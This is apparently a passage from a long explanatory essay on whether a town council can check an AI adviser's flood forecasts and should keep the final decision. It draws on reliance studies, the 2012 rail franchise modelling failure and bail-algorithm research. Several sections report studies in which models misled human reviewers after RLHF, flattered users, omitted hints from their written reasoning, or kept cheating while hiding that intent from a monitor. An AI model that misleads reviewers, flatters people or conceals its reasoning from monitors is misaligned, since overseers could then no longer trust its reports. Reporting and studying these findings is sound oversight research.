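| People earn money for accuracy and get immediate feedback | Lowers deference to wrong advice | Moderate for puzzles: one large experiment that combined the two |
| People have to answer for their accuracy | Lowers deference | Limited: an older experiment with a flying task |
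| People have little time | Has no clear effect on following advice, but makes mistakes harder to correct | Limited: one experiment with puzzles |
| People have training in AI and decision-making | May lower deference to wrong advice | Weak: a comparison of groups that also differed in other ways |
| The adviser sometimes declines to advise | Raises acceptance among self-rated experts | Weak: one experiment, with sound advice only |
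| People decide as a group | Raises deference or leaves it unchanged | Weak: few experiments, none with a council |
| The advice comes from an AI instead of a person | Varies from task to task | Mixed: higher for numerical estimates, no difference among Dutch officials or cadets |

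## Whether a council can check the modelling

Distrusting an AI adviser can improve a council's decisions only if somebody can tell a sound analysis from a faulty one. Review is meaningful only if the reviewers could find a material error in the analysis and have the power to act on it. An error is material if correcting it could change the decision, so even a small error can be material. At a 3.5 per cent discount rate, relocation comes out 2.9 million ahead of the wall, but that lead disappears if relocation prevents only 3.38 million of flood damage a year while the wall still prevents 3.5 million.

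### Five conditions for meaningful review

Reviewers need access to the assumptions. If a report gives only the net present values, they can't see that the wall's benefit depends on an assumed 1 in 20 chance of a serious flood each year. They also need expertise in the assumption they are checking. A hydrologist can judge the flood risk and a finance officer can judge the discount rate, but neither is qualified to check the other's figure.

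Reviewers need time to read carefully, but members may get their papers only days before a vote. Reviewers also need a source of information independent of the adviser, such as river records, a builder's quote or a resident who remembers the last flood. Without one, they can check only whether the analysis is internally consistent. Lastly, they need the power to delay the vote, order a new calculation or reject the project based on what they find.

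A weakness in one condition limits what the others can achieve. Suppose the reviewers can see the faulty assumption in 90 per cent of cases, recognise that it is faulty in 60 per cent of those, and persuade the council to act in 80 per cent of those. They would then stop about 43 of every 100 material errors. Even if the council always acted on their warnings, they would stop only 54.

### What laypeople can check

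Checking a model involves several different tasks, and a council member with no technical training can do some of them well.

| What to check | Question in the flood town | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Is 3.5 million a year for 30 years worth 64.4 million today? | Anyone with a spreadsheet |
| Assumptions | Is the chance of a serious flood really 1 in 20? | Members can ask where the figure came from, but need a specialist to judge it |
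| Omissions | Does the wall push water into the next village? | Residents for local effects, specialists for technical ones |
| Predictions | How much damage will the wall prevent over 30 years? | Nobody directly until the years have passed |

Laypeople may be better than experts at finding some omissions. An analyst in another city may not know that the only road to the hospital runs through the lower streets. Council members can also compare two documents and ask why they use different figures, which takes patience more than training.

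### The West Coast rail franchise

Councils and ministers had trouble checking models long before they had AI advisers. In 2012 the British Department for Transport held a competition for the right to run trains between London and Glasgow. Bidders promised to make payments to the government for many years, so a company that overestimated passenger numbers could win the contract and later run out of money. To reduce that risk, the department could require the bidder's parent company to commit a loan to the train operator.

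The size of the loan was supposed to come from a financial model that tested each bid in 500 economic scenarios. The department wanted a loan large enough that the operator would fail in no more than 22 of them, or 4.4 per cent.

On 15 August the department announced that First Group would get the contract. Virgin, which had run the line since 1997, took legal action, and on 3 October the department cancelled the competition. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), officials found the errors only while preparing to defend the decision in court. The cancelled competition, the legal preparations and the reviews had cost an estimated £8.9 million by December.

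Sam Laidlaw, a non-executive member of the department's board, led an inquiry into what had gone wrong. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) explains that the model gave its loan figures in 2010 prices, but officials read them as future amounts that already included inflation. This made the figures nearly 50 per cent too low. Labelling the results "2010 prices" might have been enough to prevent the mistake.

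The model also contained a questionable assumption about how strongly rail revenue responds to economic growth. It used a value of 1.4, from one edition of a forecasting handbook, but the department told bidders it would adjust their revenue forecasts using 1.8, from an earlier edition. With 1.8 in the model, some loans would have needed to be two to three times the size the department requested. Accountants at Ernst & Young estimated that, with the loans the department requested, the operator could have failed in about 30 per cent of scenarios.

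Officials had built the model to design a different part of the contract, which adjusted payments when the economy grew faster or slower than expected. They did not check it further when they started using it to set loans, and the inquiry found no record of a model audit. They also kept the model from the bidders, partly because they feared a challenge to it, even though the bidders had the strongest reason to look for mistakes.

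On 27 June a committee of senior officials departed from the published method and set the loans partly by its own judgement, at £190 million for First and £40 million for Virgin. But the papers sent to a more senior committee and to the minister stated that the loans came from the 500 scenarios and the 4.4 per cent limit. Even if the minister had understood the model perfectly, she would have been checking a calculation that hadn't produced the figures she was given.

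Several people did ask questions. One official asked for an assurance that the department had followed its published process, and the project leader replied that the process was robust. The senior committee postponed its decision by two days to get more information, and received a paper with another inaccurate statement. When a junior minister asked whether First had bid too much, a member of the project team replied that the bids had been through a "rigorous risk adjustment process". Virgin sent the department a report in which a consultancy called the department's approach to risk structurally flawed. An official reviewed it and found no reason to stop the award.

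Most of these questions went back to the team that had run the competition, so the answers were not an independent check. Laidlaw also blamed unclear responsibilities, overstretched staff and pressure to finish on time. He saw no evidence of bias against Virgin and took no view on whether another bidder would have won without the errors.

### The rules Britain adopted afterwards

The government asked Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to examine how departments check their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that one senior person be responsible for each important model throughout its life. It also recommended that reports using a model's results summarise how experts had checked and challenged it, and that departments say openly if they had lacked time for proper checks.

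The review led to a manual for government analysts. Its revised edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), divides the work among four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person may take several roles on a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people.

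The manual separates verification, which tests whether an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which tests whether it suits its purpose. A model like the one in the rail competition could pass verification for its original job but fail validation for a new one. Analysts should also keep a log that describes each assumption, its effect and reliability, and who made and approved it.

Only some of these rules are mandatory. The manual uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which officials can depart from if they explain why. It requires an independent check but only recommends what the assumptions log should contain. For AI and other models whose workings are hard to inspect, the manual relies more on careful design and on experts who test the results. A town could adopt these rules with its engineers as assurers, but it would still have to find engineers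 who could test a flood forecast.

Departments were slow to adopt the earlier version. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found that the person checking a model usually worked in the same team as the person who built it. In one department, auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. The public could find no information on 45 of the 75 important models sampled. Departments also tended to give decision-makers a single best estimate with little analysis of its uncertainty.

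### How many errors people find

Even independent checkers miss many errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), the American researcher Raymond Panko gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and took steps to stop them rushing. Working alone, they found 63 per cent of the errors. They then checked it again in groups of three, and the groups found 83 per cent, according to Panko's later paper *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008).

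If each student had independently missed 37 per cent of the errors, three together would have found about 95 per cent (1 − 0.37³). The difference suggests that some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find, so adding reviewers with the same training helps less than it seems to. A council needs reviewers who are likely to miss different errors.

*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) reports that people write 95 to 98 per cent of spreadsheet formulas correctly but find only 50 to 60 per cent of planted errors. The comparison is a little unfair, since many formulas are easy to write and the errors that survive are often hard to see. But even if each formula has only a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 50 formulas has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error. A check that finds 60 per cent of errors reduces that chance to 33 per cent.

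Research also suggests that the pace of a review and the choice of reviewer affect how many errors are found. *Sarbanes-Oxley* cites a study of software in which hasty inspectors found errors in 1.3 per cent of lines and unhurried ones in 2.0 per cent. In a study of proofreading, people found 59 per cent of the wrong words in their own writing but 76 per cent of those in other people's, which supports the rule that analysts should not be the only ones to check their work. Experience with the tool may matter less. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones.

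*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used 97 errors that people had made naturally, because planted errors might be easier or harder to find. Inspectors found 56 per cent of the errors, including 69 per cent of slips in carrying out a correct idea and 48 per cent of mistakes in the idea itself. Two commercial-style checking programs found almost none, but they looked for suspicious patterns in formulas and were far simpler than today's AI systems.

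Council members reviewing a flood model would probably do worse than Panko's students, who inspected every formula in a small spreadsheet. Unlike that spreadsheet, a flood model also depends on what a river will do in 30 years.

### When checking is easier than making

People who want to keep humans in charge of capable AI systems often argue that checking a plan is easier than making one. This is clearly true of some tasks. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but only seconds to confirm that 89 × 97 is right. A school timetable can take weeks to devise, yet a teacher can quickly check whether any class has two lessons at once. A mathematical proof can take years to find and much less time to verify, especially if its author writes it in a form that a computer can check line by line.

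Unlike some answers, a flood forecast doesn't contain everything needed to check it. A council can verify that a flood wall fits its budget and meets building standards, but the forecast of avoided damage depends on future floods. To test it now, the town would have to commission another forecast, which could take as much work as the first and share its mistakes.

Even waiting may not settle the question. The wall is worth far less if the yearly chance of a serious flood is 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 20, but over its whole 30-year life the town could easily see the same number of floods in both cases:

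| Serious floods in 30 years | Probability if the yearly chance is 1 in 20 | Probability if the yearly chance is 1 in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 36% |
| One | 34% | 37% |
| Two or more | 45% | 26% |

Two floods would be only weak evidence for the higher risk. The town's engineers can get better evidence from longer river records and data from similar rivers, although those records become less useful if the climate changes.

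Members can still ask how much an assumption would have to change to alter the ranking, and they don't need a better forecast to do so. If relocation and the wall both prevented 13 per cent less damage than forecast, relocation would lose its lead. Lowering the assumed probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 30 cuts the expected damage by a third, so members could reasonably conclude that the model can't establish which option is better.

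### Whether explanations help

An AI adviser could make checking easier by explaining its recommendation, but early experiments were disappointing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and people did no better with them than with the answer alone.

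*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) proposes a reason. It argues that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Many explanations describe which factors influenced the system, which doesn't show whether the answer is correct. For example, the adviser might say that it favoured the wall because of rising flood risk, which gives members nothing to check. If it instead said that the river had flooded three times in 60 years and named the records, a member could check them.

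A maze experiment supports this argument. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the proposed route easy to trace. Explanations that took as much effort to check as the maze did not help in the same way.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's fluent answers to factual questions. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contradicted itself. AI analyses also had mixed effects in a 2026 medical exam experiment by Cheng, Chan and colleagues.

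An AI system's explanation may also leave out what produced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Newer models may behave differently, but a council shouldn't treat an AI system's account of its reasoning as a complete list of its assumptions.

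### Why training for approval can produce convincing errors

Developers often train language models on human judgements. People compare or rate a model's answers, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but when they can't, the training also rewards mistakes they fail to notice.

If reviewers approve every correct answer and miss some of the wrong ones, the share they approve is:

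c + (1 − c) × m

If half of a model's answers are correct, and reviewers approve all of those and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, they approve 70 per cent of answers overall. Training can increase approval by making more answers correct, which is the intended result, or by making reviewers miss more of the wrong ones. If reviewers come to approve 70 per cent of wrong answers and the model is no more accurate, overall approval rises to 85 per cent, but the share of approved answers that are correct falls from 71 to 59 per cent.

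Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs, without instructing them to mislead anyone. They then gave people a few minutes to judge the results. After training, people approved a larger share of the answers and more often mistook wrong ones for right ones, though the answers were no more accurate. Some programs passed the reviewers' simple tests but failed on other cases.

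These reviewers had little time, and an experiment on a few tasks can't show how common the problem is in commercial systems. But a related failure soon appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

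Training against an automated checker can have a similar result. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning and detect cheating on programming tasks. The monitor worked well at first. When they penalised the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing that intention down.

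A town would run the same risk if it trained its adviser on which reports the council approved. The reports might become more accurate, or they might just become less likely to prompt questions from members. The approval rate would rise either way, so the town would need a measure of accuracy that did not depend on the members' opinion.

### Plans chosen for how they will look

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The paper describes a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system can work out many complicated sequences of actions and predict what the vault's camera would record for each. People then choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best.

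In one sequence, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video shows the diamond safe in the vault, which is exactly what the camera will record, so people watching it can't see anything wrong. Yet the system may have had to represent the theft internally to predict the video correctly. The research problem is how to get that information out.

The obvious method is to train a second program, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases where people know the answer. But two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the system has worked out into an answer, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the correct answer for training. Christiano,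 Cotra and Xu considered many ways to favour the reporter that translates and described a counterexample to each.

A council might choose flood projects by looking at predicted photographs, budgets and satisfaction surveys. The photographs could show dry streets because a flood wall had sent the water into the next village. The prediction would be correct, and an independent check of every figure in it would find no mistake.

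The thought experiment assumes that the system has information it doesn't report. An ordinary flood adviser may never have considered the next village, in which case no reporter could extract the information. Human contractors can also present a flattering view of their work, but a council can question them and inspect the site, whereas it can't inspect the results of a plan that hasn't been carried out.

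### AI critics and debate

Another AI system might find errors that people miss. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise computer code. To train it, contractors inserted mistakes into code and wrote descriptions of them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and that people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63 per cent of cases involving naturally occurring errors. It also reported problems that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

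False alarms can take up much of a council's time even if the critic is good. If 10 of every 100 analyses contain a material error, a critic that catches 60 per cent of them and wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound analyses will raise 15 alarms. Only six will be real, and somebody has to work out which. Programmers can often settle such a dispute by running the code, but council members can't test a forecast that way.

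How a critic helps also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it when it showed only search results and evidence. The most accurate method they describe for dividing the work used the AI's rating when it was confident and a human's when it was not. This requires that the AI's confidence be a good guide to its accuracy, which a town could test for short-term forecasts but hardly for ones decades ahead.

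In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. The judge wouldn't have to understand the whole analysis, only the point on which the two sides finally disagreed.

In early experiments, short exchanges did not help human judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, reports better results with longer debates. Judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, after two language models that had read it argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. The models could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

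A newer experiment used questions on which people already had strong opinions, as council members often do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser or two opposing ones. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 per cent compared with a single adviser. People with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic gained more from debate than sceptics did.

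These results are encouraging, particularly since a single persuasive chatbot can lead many people to a worse choice. But the researchers knew the right answers, and in the story experiment the judges could rely on genuine quotations. Debaters in the town could likewise quote its river records or a builder's estimate. But they may have no document that settles whether serious floods will come every 20 years or every 30, and the judge might then choose the better speaker.

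Long arguments are also hard to check. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) that a dishonest debater could construct an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knew it was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since designed a form of debate to prevent this, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Their mathematical guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions aren't too sensitive to small errors in the steps. The flood ranking is unlikely to qualify, because a change of a few per cent can reverse it.

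### What is left if the council must trust the checker

If members can't judge the flood forecast or the AI checker that examined it, they have moved their trust from one system to another. This can still be an improvement, because testing a checker is easier than testing a forecast. The town can plant errors in an old analysis and count how many the checker finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, its true detection rate for similar errors is probably between 68 and 99 per cent. The test can't measure how well the checker finds errors nobody thought to plant, and a checker built on the same model as the adviser may be especially likely to miss those.

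A council that cannot check the modelling has only formal authority over the estimates. Its members can still weigh the projects by their own values, choose who does the checking, and refuse to treat a small difference between two projects as meaningful.

Council members can also decide how much money to risk on a forecast they can't check. If all three projects brought only half the expected benefit, the town would lose 16.3 million on relocation and 7.8 million on the wall, but would still gain 3.7 million from the wetland. Members who distrusted the forecast but couldn't find a mistake in it would have a good reason to build the wetland.

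## Whether people should keep the decision

If an AI adviser forecasts better than anyone in town and nobody on the council can check its forecasts, the council might serve residents better by letting it decide. The argument for letting it decide has three premises: the AI system predicts the results of projects better than people do, people's overrides make decisions worse, and the quality of the results is what matters.

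### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl reviewed about 20 studies predicting, for example, who would do well in training or commit another crime after parole. Formulas that combined a few facts nearly always did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts in only 6 to 16 per cent.

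Meehl also gave the best-known example of a justified override. A formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 per cent, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg, so it makes sense to disregard the formula. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions.

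The more accurate an adviser is, the more selective a council has to be about overriding it. If an adviser picks the better of two projects 95 times in 100 and the council overrides it 10 times, the council can at best match the adviser's record. If those overrides include all five of the adviser's mistakes, the council corrects five decisions and spoils five. If they include only two of the mistakes, the council ends up with 89 good decisions instead of 95.

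### People and AI working together

To test whether people make poor use of good advice, researchers compare people working with an AI system to people alone and to the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

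The average conceals a large difference. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than leaving the AI alone. One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, had both results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
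|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the town's engineers might improve an AI adviser's estimate of building costs, but the council members might make its flood forecast worse.

The same researchers found a similar pattern with generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to search for experiments and extract the results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (by 0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers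 at each stage themselves, so they may also have missed mistakes by the agents.

Both analyses may slightly overstate the loss. They compare the combination with whichever side scored higher in the same experiment, and the higher of two uncertain scores is on average too high, for the same reason that the flood project with the best estimate tends to fall short of it. A council also has to decide whom to trust before it sees the scores.

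In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task, though this is only a correlation. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI both answered the whole question, and only three experiments assigned the parts in advance. Researchers have therefore hardly tested the kind of arrangement in which a council leaves flood forecasts to the adviser and compares the projects itself.

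### Judges who override risk scores

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges' bail decisions in a large American city. An algorithm there predicts whether defendants will miss court or be arrested for a new crime if released before trial, and it recommends release or detention. Judges often override its recommendations.

A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to help estimate how the people strict judges detained would have behaved.

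Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, a rise of 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar defendants, but they seemed to make better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

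A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 bail hearings, in about half of which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76 per cent when the judge had, but seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate. Always following the algorithm would have produced worse decisions, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also made the decisions worse.

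The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the first, the researchers let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. In the second, researchers tested an algorithm's recommendations unchanged, and these were stricter than the judge's decisions. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail too readily, since the amount of risk that justifies bail depends on how much a court values freedom compared with safety. The algorithms and courts also differed.

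Officials can usefully override an AI system when they have information of their own, like the Pennsylvania child-welfare staff in the study by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova.

Public pressure may not make overrides better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. Council members who want to avoid blame for a flood may also find it safer to follow the adviser shortly before an election.

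In a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, conclude that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. This weakens both the claim that judges spoil good advice on a large scale and the claim that advice improves their decisions.

### Choices without a right answer

Researchers can score bail decisions because the law gives judges a fairly narrow goal, which is to release most defendants while limiting misconduct. They have no such goal for scoring a council's choice between flood protection and housing.

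The town could, for example, spend its 40 million on the wall or on homes for 200 families on its waiting list. If both would last 30 years and the adviser correctly predicts that the wall will prevent 3.5 million of damage a year, the wall's benefit comes to 17,500 a year for each family that could have been housed. Members who think that housing a family is worth more than that should vote for the homes, and the rest should vote for the wall. If the adviser had recommended the wall, a vote for the homes would count as an override. But both groups can accept every forecast in the report, so neither an experiment nor the river's later behaviour could show which of them was right.

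This defence applies only to disagreements about values. A member who rejects the wall because she thinks the river rarely floods is making her own forecast, and the research on experts and judges gives her good reason to doubt it.

Even if an AI system learned the residents' values, it would need a rule for combining them, and better predictions can't establish which rule is fair. Someone who cares only about results could argue that the system should survey every household and recommend whatever residents want most. But if 60 per cent of residents slightly prefer the wall and 40 per cent badly need housing, counting each resident equally favours the wall, while weighting preferences by strength may favour the homes.

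In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes separating the two questions. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would choose the policies most likely to raise it. An AI system could take the markets' place. But the representatives would have to include everything people care about in the measure, and weight it correctly, before anyone had seen the projects. The flood town's members, for example, might not think about keeping elderly neighbours together until a plan threatened to separate them.

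Democracies do hand over some decisions once they have agreed on a goal. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet an inflation target chosen by the government, currently 2 per cent. Anyone can see whether the Bank has met the target, and Parliament can take the power back. Even this decision isn't purely technical, because higher rates hurt borrowers and help savers. A council could delegate the timing of drain maintenance in a similar way, but it has no single target that would settle whether 200 families should leave their homes.

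### Accepting advice by default

On the factual questions, a council can take a position between obeying an AI adviser and second-guessing every figure. Lange (2025) develops one in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He starts from preemptionism, a view that some philosophers hold about human experts. They argue that if an expert is right more often than you are, you should replace your own reasons with the expert's conclusion, because mixing in your own opinion will only make you less accurate.

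Lange objects that this is riskier with AI than with human experts. A successful system can seem infallible, so users may assume it has already considered everything they know. It may also give no reasons that could replace their own.

The preemptionists' claim about accuracy is right in some cases and wrong in others. If the adviser's estimates have a typical error of a, the town engineer's have a typical error of e, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the most accurate average gives the engineer's estimate this weight:

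(a² − ρae) / (a² + e² − 2ρae)

Suppose the adviser's forecasts have a typical error of 5 per cent and the engineer's 10 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the engineer is 20 per cent, which gives a weighted average with a typical error of about 4.5 per cent, lower than the adviser's alone. Equal weights raise the error to 5.6 per cent, which is worse than ignoring the engineer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both people used the same river records, the best weight for the engineer is zero. A less accurate person can therefore improve a forecast, but only if they have different information and their forecast gets a small enough weight.

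Lange's own rule is to accept a reliable system's output by default and to withhold acceptance for any of four reasons:

| Reason to withhold | Example in the flood town |
|---|---|
| The question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable | Engineers tested the adviser on river floods, and the council asks about a storm surge from the sea |
| The system shows bias or repeated errors | It underestimated the cost of the last four walls |
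| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | The national flood agency's forecast is half as high |
| The user has a relevant reason that the system probably didn't consider | A resident knows of a blocked drain that isn't on any map |

He describes this rule as adding the AI's output to a person's own reasons, but in ordinary cases it requires the person to defer to the AI, so in practice it is closer to preemptionism with exceptions.

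By his standard, few current AI systems deserve this treatment. A system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on that accuracy, and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Some medical imaging systems come close. A flood adviser might qualify when it predicts next week's water levels, which the town can compare with the river, but not when it predicts how much damage a wall will prevent over 30 years.

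The last reason in the table, Meehl's broken leg, is the easiest to misuse. Many of the weaker bail judges presumably believed they had information the algorithm lacked. Lange also expects his rule to preserve human expertise, because people have to stay alert for exceptions. That seems optimistic if they accept the advice nearly every time. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but it is a warning to any town that counts on its engineers to catch the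 adviser's mistakes.

### Keeping people as a safety check

Other arguments for leaving decisions to people don't depend on people being better forecasters. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could be much safer if it worked as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. He contrasted this with an agent, which would act on its conclusion. He criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference.

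Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012). He argued that Google Maps is safe partly because drivers want something simple, a short journey, and can understand the route. A system that plans in a complicated world has to search through far more plans than people could read, then select which consequences of the best plans to show them. Its designers would still have to work out what counts as a good plan and what people need to know about it. A town faces a small version of this problem when its adviser selects three flood projects from 10,000 and summarises each on one page.

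Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that economic competition would favour AI agents over tools that leave decisions to people, even if everyone agreed that the tools were safer. An organisation that waits for a person to approve each step will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. A system that can act also learns more, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. The spread of agentic AI since then, including the Emirati government's plans for it, fits his prediction.

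His argument applies less to councils than to companies. A month's delay in approving the flood wall costs the town about 0.3 million in expected damage, while the project's net present value is 24.4 million. A share-trading firm that waited a month would lose the trade. The pressure on councils is more likely to come from crowded agendas, or from governments that set targets for speed.

A human vote is therefore a practical safety check on large public projects. It will stop a plan that members can recognise as bad, such as one that demolishes a hospital, but it offers little protection against a plan whose faults nobody can see. Yudkowsky's reply shows why a tool isn't automatically safe, but it gives a town no reason to remove the vote, because an agent with the same faults as the tool would build the project without asking.

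### What the public accepts

Another argument for keeping the decision is that people may not accept a government in which AI decides. For *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. Participants rated two uses of AI in politics from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

| Use of AI | Average in the UK | Average in Japan |
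|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots making decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British participants gave AI that makes the decisions the lowest possible rating. But almost half gave the same rating to AI that only helps, so keeping a human vote wouldn't satisfy everyone. British graduates viewed AI that helps more favourably than other people did, and AI that decides less favourably.

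Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, found that support for AI in both countries was lower for complex or discretionary decisions than for routine administration. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported on a separate British survey of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta. In that survey, 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and the public sector shouldn't use it.

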